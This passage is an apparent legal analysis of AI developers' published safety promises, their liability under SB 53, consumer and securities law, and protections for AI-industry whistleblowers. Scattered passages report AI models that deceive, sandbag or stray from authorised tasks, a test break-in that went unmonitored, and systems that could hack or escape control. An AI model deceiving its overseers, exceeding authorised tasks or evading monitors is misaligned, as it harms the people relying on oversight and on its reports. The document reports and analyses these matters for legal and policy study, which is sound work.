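A court can avoid some of these difficulties if the developer has published a promise. The plaintiff then has to prove only that the company did less than it said it would, not how much testing was enough. Developers have made many such statements in safety frameworks, system cards, blog posts and the filings required before a company sells shares to the public.

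A system card reports tests that staff have already run, so the test logs can show whether it is accurate. A framework mostly sets out what the company will do, and breaking such a promise doesn't by itself show that the company lied, because it might have honestly promised a safeguard in 2025 and changed its mind in 2026. To prove fraud, a plaintiff would usually have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept repeating it after abandoning it.

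### Specific promises and vague ones

Courts disregard puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. In 2017 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal of a suit by Hewlett-Packard's investors, who complained that the company had promoted its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it. The court treated the code as aspirations, which could not be objectively false.

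AI developers' statements range from aspirations of that kind to promises that a lawyer could check against a calendar.

| Statement | How specific it is | What could show that it was false or broken |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" | Vague | A record of managers recognising such a conflict and choosing speed |
| OpenAI would not release a model rated High before putting safeguards in place | Specific | The release date, and the date each safeguard began working |
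| OpenAI would give each new model a risk tier in four categories | Specific | Files containing no such assessment |
| OpenAI ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, as California's attorney general describes its assurances | Fairly specific | Records of which tests the monitors covered |

Some public pledges are so loose that a company can't break them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It asks companies to commission outside safety checks but sets no mandatory timeline or penalty, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

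The word "safe" is harder to classify. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, reports that in its suit against OpenAI, Florida seeks to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. The word might be puffery on a billboard, but it would be much more specific in an answer to a parent who asked whether a 13-year-old could use the product.

### Who can sue over a false statement

The same misleading sentence can break several laws, which differ in what the plaintiff has to prove.

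| Law | Who can sue | Must someone have relied on the statement? | Must the company have known it was false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general and some local prosecutors; private plaintiffs who lost money or property | Private plaintiffs must have; prosecutors need only show that it was likely to deceive | No |
| SB 53 | The attorney general | No | No, but the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
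| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No, if it was likely to mislead reasonable consumers | No |
| Federal securities fraud rule (10b-5) | Investors; the Securities and Exchange Commission | Investors must have, though courts often presume it | Yes, or the company must have been reckless |
| Securities Act, section 11 | Buyers of shares sold under a registration statement | Usually not | No |

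In all of these, the statement must also be material. For consumers, this generally means it would probably affect a decision, such as whether to use a product. For investors, it means a reasonable investor would think the statement significantly changed the overall information available.

A developer might argue that the First Amendment protects its safety framework more strongly than advertising because the framework contributes to public debate. California's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had answered critics of its Asian factories in press releases and letters. The court held that a company's factual claims about its own operations could be commercial speech if made to promote sales. An executive's essay on the future of humanity would have a better claim to full protection.

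Consumer regulators can act before anyone is injured. In 2002 Microsoft settled FTC allegations that it had overstated the security of Passport, its sign-in service, although the agency knew of no breach.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. It also penalises developers with annual revenue above $500 million for failing to follow their own frameworks. The good-faith exemption covers statements but not that failure, so a company that honestly misread its framework could still have broken the law.

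### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had promised in the framework to put safeguards in place before releasing such a model.

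OpenAI had some safeguards, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities. But the Midas Project complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the safeguards the framework required against a model that deceives its operators, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

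OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interprets the framework as requiring the extra protections only if a model combines High cybersecurity capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's system card.

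The clarification is the weakest part of OpenAI's answer, because the company published it alongside the model whose release is in dispute. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI has conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

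OpenAI could also argue that it applied the High rating as a precaution, since it wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. A judge might hesitate to penalise a company for rating its own model too severely. But if the framework's duties depend on the rating, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that they didn't apply to a model it had rated High.

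A court resolving the dispute would want earlier drafts of the disputed passage and messages showing how staff understood it before the release. If the safety team had always read the passage as OpenAI now does, the company's position would be much stronger. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the state has taken no known public action over this release.

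In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, which depends less on interpretation than the first. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI wrote that it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

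OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its work and the newer document showed how its practices matched legal requirements. That answers the allegation for cybersecurity, which OpenAI assesses under both documents, but not for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not cover. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they make under their frameworks, so keeping the results private could itself be a violation, though a less worrying one than never having assigned the tiers.

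### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

The August 2026 dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, depended on what "disbanded" meant. After the *Financial Times* report, a spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

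According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that OpenAI gave responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article.

A reorganisation like this could weaken safety work, because no single team would see all the risks together. It could also improve it, by putting risk specialists beside the engineers who build the models. Neither possibility shows that OpenAI broke a promise. The Safety Advisory Group reviews models and advises on release under the Preparedness Framework, so a litigant would have to find tasks that the framework gave to the Preparedness team and that nobody did after July.

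OpenAI's denial is also a public statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, so SB 53 could apply to it. Job descriptions, budgets and meeting records would show whether a team still existed in practice. If several specialists still worked together under one manager, the denial would be at least reasonable, as the good-faith exemption requires.

### Executives' warnings in the nonprofits' suit

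The four nonprofits that sued five AI developers on 12 November rely heavily on the companies' own warnings of danger. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Elon Musk, who compared AI development to "summoning the demon". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Mark Zuckerberg's acknowledgement of concerns about keeping control of superintelligence.

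The plaintiffs use these statements to argue that the companies knew about the risks and carried on. Hearsay is a small obstacle, since a chief executive can speak for the company, but some of the quotations predate the companies and so can't be their statements. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Musk made his remark about the demon in 2014, years before he started xAI. Those quotations may still show what the two men believed.

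The forecasts also cover much more than the defendants' products. Amodei's 25% presumably includes what governments, criminals and other developers might do, so it is not an estimate of the harm from Anthropic's next model. It is also hard to accuse people of hiding a danger they have loudly warned about. That may be why the plaintiffs concentrate on the Unfair Competition Law's bans on unlawful and unfair practices (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*) rather than on deception.

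Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices the plaintiffs object to: allowing AI systems to improve themselves recursively, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

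The plaintiffs want an order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one it had on the day they sued. According to EconoTimes, they also want to stop AI systems from independently directing or conducting research into more capable ones.

No defendant had filed a response as of 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately reply to Reuters, whose report Claims Journal published as *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Even so, several objections are predictable.

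The companies will probably start by challenging standing, meaning the plaintiffs' right to bring the case. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. Swenson reported that the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threats. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted staff time as lost money or property when an organisation spent it responding to a threat to its mission, separately from preparing the lawsuit. That ruling helps the plaintiffs a great deal, but a group founded to campaign about AI may struggle to show that it diverted resources from other work to do so.

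Another likely objection is that the harm is speculative. The plaintiffs can answer with incidents that have already happened, including an attempted hack of the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. These are much better evidence than forecasts of extinction. But they are weak support for the requested order, because a judge could respond by requiring better containment and monitoring without stopping the development of more capable models. Hetzscholdt makes the related point that developers may be able to control their systems adequately without fully understanding them, as people do with aircraft and medicines.

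The remedy may be the plaintiffs' biggest problem. A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at hacking, so a judge would need some way to decide whether it was "more capable". The order would leave foreign developers free to continue. California courts can also decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex economic policy, as an appeal court did in a 2001 case about healthcare contracts, *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare*. The companies would argue that legislators should decide whether to halt AI development.

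The companies also face pressure not to slow down. Bot Mutiny notes a separate suit, reported by CBS News, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who does not have to show lost money, sued OpenAI under the same law in mid-November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models.

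OpenAI has acknowledged that its main monitors did not cover the tests that led to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. That gives the claim a strong starting point, but the state still has to identify the false assurance. The gap in monitoring might not contradict a statement that OpenAI monitored its training runs, but it would make a statement that OpenAI monitored all high-risk experiments plainly untrue.

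The state also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. Under that approach, OpenAI's earlier warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks could help the state prove that the company knew of the danger. But the paint companies had sold a product to the public, whereas the July break-in came from an internal test.

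### Warnings to investors

Companies have a strong incentive to describe risks fully when they sell shares, because investors cannot easily sue over a risk that the company disclosed. Anthropic amended its registration statement on 10 November as it prepared to go public. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic warned in the amended statement that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. This warning protects Anthropic against investors' claims but gives other plaintiffs evidence that the company knew catastrophe was possible. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because lawyers write risk disclosures to cover every serious risk, including ones that managers consider remote.

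A warning can mislead if the company presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the western states revived a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent. Investors alleged that the company had referred them to earlier warnings about privacy and security risks without disclosing a flaw it had already found in Google+. A developer that warned that its AI agents "could" attack outside systems might face a similar claim if it knew they already had.

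Opinions can also mislead investors. Under *Omnicare* (2015), a company that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" in a registration statement may be liable if it omits facts that undercut the basis for that belief, such as a warning from its own safety reviewers. Investors would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, because section 11 of the Securities Act generally makes the company liable even for honest mistakes.

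Plaintiffs would have to prove that the omission was material. For uncertain events, the Supreme Court weighs how likely the event is against how large its effect would be. Suppose a developer worth $900 billion has skipped a test, which leaves a 1% chance of an accident that would halve its value. The expected loss is $4.5 billion, or 0.5% of the company's value. That is a small share, but many investors would want to know about a 1% chance of losing half their money.

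### Releases that OpenAI held back

OpenAI can also point to occasions when its safety process led it to give up a planned release. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

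OpenAI's delay of a flagship model in September is the best public evidence that its safety reviews can stop a release. The delay is more persuasive than another statement of values because it is expensive. It followed an August slowdown on an earlier Astra model over cybersecurity. Also in September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesperson then said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, according to Claims Journal. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

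All of these decisions came after the July break-in, and some came while states were suing, so records from before July would be better evidence of how OpenAI usually acted.

A court might not let OpenAI use the GPT-6.1 decision to defend an earlier release. Evidence rules generally prevent a party from proving that it was careful on one occasion by showing that it was careful on another. They make an exception for an organisation's routines, but one cancelled launch is very unlikely to count as routine practice. The decision is more relevant to a claim that the safety process was a sham. It could also help a plaintiff who found that OpenAI had released another model with equally bad results.

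### Do penalties lead companies to promise less?

If a company is liable only for what it promises, its lawyers have a reason to remove promises. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that under SB 53 "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A developer that promises three tests and runs two breaks the law, even though it runs more tests than a developer that complies by promising and running only one.

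Frameworks have become looser in some respects. Anthropic had committed to pause regardless of what rivals did, but later dropped that commitment. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, allowed a model's release only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version allows the release of High-capability models with sufficient safeguards, and no longer tracks persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk. Part of OpenAI's change may be relabelling, because the older scale measured risk after safeguards and the newer one measures the model's abilities, so a model with dangerous abilities and strong protections might have passed under both.

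Fear of SB 53 cannot easily explain OpenAI's changes, which came before the law passed. Anthropic made its change in February 2026, after the law took effect, but gave competition as the reason. Some evidence also points the other way. OpenAI's governance framework, written to satisfy regulators, added loss of control to the risks it had promised to assess. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company asked California in August to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards". Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed the law before it passed.

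The penalties may be too small to change much either way. If California proved one violation for each of the three releases without risk tiers, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's annual revenue is more than $40 billion, which is about $3 million every 40 minutes. Suits by investors or under the Unfair Competition Law could cost far more, so they give lawyers a stronger reason to make the wording vaguer.

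SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public can see when a company weakens its promises. Legislators could also set minimum tests, so that a company could not reduce its liability by promising less. They would then have to choose the tests and keep updating them as new models make the old ones obsolete.

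## Which safety reports the law protects

Outsiders rarely learn that a developer has broken a safety promise unless a staff member tells them. The law may protect that person from dismissal, but protection depends more on what they report and whom they tell than on whether they are right.

Congress has written whistleblower laws one industry at a time. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from CITP, a research centre at Princeton University, lists laws for nuclear energy (1978) and the federal government (1989), among others. AI has no such law, and most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. An engineer who tells a regulator "this model could help someone make a pathogen, and we release it on Monday" may be describing a serious danger that no law forbids, in which case most state laws would not protect the report.

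### OpenAI's exit agreements

Even a legally protected employee may stay quiet if a contract makes speaking expensive. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it. In a statement that thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo said it was clear that he would lose his vested equity (shares he had already earned) within 60 days if he refused. Sayidali and colleagues valued the equity at nearly $2 million. He did not sign, and he told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical.

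Vox reported on 17 May 2024 that the agreement also barred people from mentioning that it existed. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company papers, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' shares. His signature proves that he approved the papers, but not that he had read the clause. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

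Altman may be right that OpenAI never took anyone's shares, but that is weak evidence that the clause did no harm, because OpenAI would have had little reason to take shares if the threat kept people quiet. The agreements are also poor evidence that OpenAI neglected safety, because they would have silenced a complaint about pay as effectively as one about a skipped safety test.

### The complaint to the SEC

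In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that unnamed whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the agreements. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward the SEC might pay them. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about the agreements that year, according to his office.

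The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which bars anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that an agreement silenced anybody. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form under which staff could be disciplined for discussing internal investigations without the legal department's approval, although the SEC knew of no one the form had stopped from reporting. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing employees to give up whistleblower awards.

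If the allegations against OpenAI were accurate, it probably broke the rule even though it was a private company. No public enforcement action is known. The SEC usually investigates in confidence and can close a case without announcing it, so the lack of a public outcome does not show that OpenAI complied.

The rule helps an employee worried about a dangerous model only if the danger also involves a possible securities violation, such as the company telling investors it had finished tests that it had skipped. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An employee whose report led to a $20 million penalty could receive $2 million to $6 million, while someone who reported the same skipped test only as a danger to the public would get nothing.

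### Who is covered, and for what

The table compares five sets of rules already in force with the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill that Grassley introduced with senators from both parties.

| Law | Who is covered | What they can report | Whom they can tell | Main remedies | Do confidentiality and arbitration clauses give way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | A suspected violation of federal, state or local law | Government agencies; supervisors; colleagues with power to investigate | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages, legal fees; a penalty of up to $10,000 | Confidentiality: yes, except for trade secret rules. Arbitration: usually no |
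| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a violation of SB 53 | California's attorney general; federal authorities; supervisors; covered colleagues with power to investigate | Court orders against retaliation; legal fees | Confidentiality: yes. Arbitration: not addressed |
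| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees; individual contractors | A suspected violation of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after trying to tell the employer | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees; a penalty of up to $10,000; sometimes punitive damages | Neither expressly addressed |
| Federal securities law (Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts) | Staff of public companies and their contractors; under Dodd-Frank, people who report to the SEC | Suspected securities violations and some other fraud | The SEC; under Sarbanes-Oxley, also other federal agencies, Congress and supervisors | Reinstatement; back pay, doubled under Dodd-Frank | Confidentiality: yes, for reports to the SEC. Arbitration: yes under Sarbanes-Oxley, usually no under Dodd-Frank |
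| EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others with a work connection | A breach of the AI Act | Internal channels; authorities; in limited cases, the public | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Both, if the person reasonably thought the disclosure necessary |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A violation of federal law involving AI; a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; weak security that could allow theft of an advanced model | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress; supervisors; colleagues with power to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees | Both |

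The whistleblower rules in SB 53, California's law for frontier AI developers, cover few of those developers' staff. They exclude an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

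SB 53 also defines danger narrowly. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Suppose a safety lead expects a chatbot to contribute to one teenager's suicide a month. She could not rely on this part of the law, because even 60 deaths over five years would not come from a single incident. Section 1102.5 might still protect her if she reasonably believed the company was breaking another law. Since January 2026, for example, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

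Together, the two California laws also help staff outside the safety teams. A large developer violates SB 53 if it breaks its own safety framework. If the company skips a test it promised in that framework, a product engineer who tells the attorney general is reporting illegal conduct, and section 1102.5 protects her for doing so. She may have no protection if the company never promised the test.

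New York's law comes closest to covering the engineer with the pathogen warning, because it protects reports of serious danger even when nothing illegal has happened. It also counts elected local bodies as public bodies, so it could protect someone employed in New York who tells the city council about such a danger. But several leading developers are based in California, and New York's law is unlikely to help their staff there.

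Since August 2026, the EU whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be a breach. A researcher in San Francisco could report a breach to the EU's AI Office, but might find it hard to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

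### Three people with the same information

Suppose a large, publicly traded developer skips a biological weapons test that its framework requires. Three people find out and reasonably believe that releasing the model is dangerous. A self-employed tester tells a manager at the company, a safety researcher tells an outside research group, and an engineer tells a journalist.

| Law | Contractor tells a manager | Researcher tells a research group | Engineer tells a journalist |
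|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Only if she is legally an employee | No | No |
| SB 53 | Only if she is legally an employee | No | No |
| New York section 740 | Yes | No | No |
| Federal securities law | Only if she reports suspected fraud or a securities violation | No | No |
| EU directive | Yes, if skipping the test may breach the AI Act | Probably not | Only if he meets the conditions for going public |
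| Proposed federal act | Probably | No | No |

The contractor told the right person but may still have no protection in California. Her lawyer would probably argue that she was an employee all along. California generally presumes this unless the company proves, among other things, that the work was outside its usual business. An AI developer would find it difficult to prove that testing AI models is outside its usual business.

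Testers who work for an outside evaluation organisation often have no contract of their own with the developer, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If these testers saw a company reporting only its favourable results and spoke up, even the proposed federal act might not protect them from the developer. Gitau and colleagues want the act to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Sarbanes-Oxley had a similar gap. Its original sponsors complained that narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

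The safety researcher loses protection because she sent her memo to an outside research group. None of the American laws lists private research groups as recipients of protected reports, even though such a group may understand the missing test better than most officials. SB 53 would probably have protected her if she had sent the same memo to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests advanced models.

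The engineer is in the weakest position. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper. The court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports only to the recipients it lists, which do not include journalists. Government employees have broader rights. In 2015 the US Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who was fired after telling a reporter that his agency was removing marshals from overnight missions despite a hijacking alert.

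In the EU, the engineer could go public if he had first reported the breach to the authorities and they had not acted within the time allowed, usually three months. He could go public immediately if he reasonably believed that the breach posed an imminent danger to the public. A release planned for the following week might count as such a danger.

### The proposals in Congress

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect a worker who reports a danger that breaks no law, provided the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues object that this wording is new to federal whistleblower law and would make workers prove both the danger and the inadequate response. They overstate the burden somewhat, because the bill protects people who reasonably believe the conduct meets the definition. Timing may be a bigger problem. An employee who spots a new danger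 and tells her manager the same day is not reporting a failure to respond, since nobody has had a chance to respond. Read literally, the bill might not protect her until she warns the company a second time.

The bill's remedies may also miss much of what AI researchers earn. Suppose a researcher earning $400,000 a year wins her job back after 18 months. Double back pay would come to $1.2 million, but she could still be worse off if the dismissal cost her $3 million in unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues note that courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity, and they want the bill to cover it explicitly.

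The Senate referred the bill to committee on 15 May 2025, the last action that BillTrack50 (2025) records. Twenty-two groups have since urged the committee to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They said the amendment added contractors, but the U.S. Senate bill already covers them. Neither version was known to have become law by early December 2026.

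Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of another proposal, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It has similar remedies but seems to protect fewer reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions only reports that a company has violated federal AI law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is less clear. It also protects disclosures under two paragraphs of the whistleblower law for federal employees, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers to the public. A worker could argue that the draft protects warnings about dangers that break no law. A company would reply that those paragraphs apply only to government staff. The draft would also require large developers to hire licensed private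 auditors, but its whistleblower section does not list those auditors among the people staff can safely tell.

The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Generally applicable laws such as section 1102.5 would remain in force, but a court might find that the draft blocks SB 53's whistleblower rules. A safety researcher in California could then lose protection for warning about a catastrophic risk and gain a federal right that might cover only reports of illegal conduct.

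On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed from the same proposals (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Another sponsor wanted a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The fight over overriding state laws was still going on in late November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A House bill from Ted Lieu also includes whistleblower protections but avoids that dispute, CNBC reported.

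### What companies promise their staff

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report. In a later injury case, a quarterly report to the board would be good evidence that senior people had received a warning.

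OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns offers an anonymous hotline and confirms that staff may contact government agencies. Its Preparedness Framework directs employees to the same policy if they think the company is breaking the framework.

Anthropic has also changed its contracts. In July 2024 co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, though it had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Later that year Anthropic promised in its safety policy that no such clause would prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

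A company's policy can protect reports that the law does not, such as warnings about dangers that are legal, but an employee may have trouble enforcing it. California courts sometimes treat a policy as part of the employment contract. However, technology companies usually employ staff at will, and a signed at-will agreement is hard to overcome.

### Reasons to limit protection

A company may have good reasons to keep a safety problem confidential. For example, a report on a flaw in a model's biological safeguards may describe how to get around them, in details that a regulator needs but newspaper readers do not.

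Joshua Achiam of OpenAI opposed the Right to Warn letter's proposal to protect staff who published confidential information after other channels had failed. In comments quoted by thezvi, he wrote that the policy would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose information on their own judgment, and that this could be dangerous. He also feared that leaks would damage the trust that had let staff discuss AI risk openly. The letter asked people to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, but it proposed no one other than the employee to decide when other channels had failed.

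Since 2016, a federal statute has given people immunity from trade secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists. It also may not cover warnings about dangers that break no law, so the engineer with the pathogen warning could still be sued over what she told the regulator.

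Broad protection could also cover ordinary disagreement at work. Safety staff are paid to raise objections, and section 1102.5 protects reports even when they are part of an employee's job. Gitau and colleagues want the law to presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer proves otherwise. If a safety researcher made five such reports a year, evenly spaced, she would always be within 73 days of her last one. Her employer would have to rebut the presumption whenever it disciplined her, even for poor work.

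Requiring a "substantial and specific" danger would exclude many of these disagreements. In 2008 a federal appeals court considered the case of a US Park Police chief who lost her job after telling the *Washington Post* that her force was understaffed. The court said judges should weigh how likely the harm was, when it might occur and how serious it would be. A researcher who wrote that AI might someday kill everyone could easily show that the harm was serious, but would have difficulty showing that it was likely or imminent. A researcher who wrote that the company had switched off its filter for pathogen questions that morning, with the model already on sale, would have a much better claim to protection.

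## Proving that a dismissal was retaliation

Even if the law protects a worker's report, she still has to show that it was connected to her dismissal. Managers almost never write that they are dismissing someone for warning a regulator, and the company usually offers another reason, which may be true. Much of the law on retaliation therefore deals with cases in which the company had both reasons for the dismissal.

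### California's two-step test

Under section 1102.6 of California's Labor Code, a worker who sues under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, must show by a preponderance of the evidence that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. If she does, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". SB 53 sets the same test for the safety staff it covers.

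Justice Leondra Kruger explained the test in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* (2022). Wallen Lawson stocked shops for the paint manufacturer PPG. He said his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint in colours no customer wanted, so that the shops would sell it off cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained to an ethics hotline, and PPG eventually told the supervisor to stop. Months later PPG dismissed Lawson, who had often missed his sales targets, on the recommendation of that supervisor and the supervisor's boss.

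A federal judge ruled for PPG before trial because Lawson had not shown that the company's stated reason for firing him was a pretext, or a false reason hiding the real one. The judge had used an older test from discrimination law, which looks for a single true motive. Kruger, writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court, held that whistleblowers do not have to prove pretext. Lawson could meet his burden even if his poor sales were a genuine reason, as long as retaliation also contributed. He had not yet won, because a federal appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to apply the right test, according to National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Ruling Affords Whistleblowers Greater Protection from Retaliation*.

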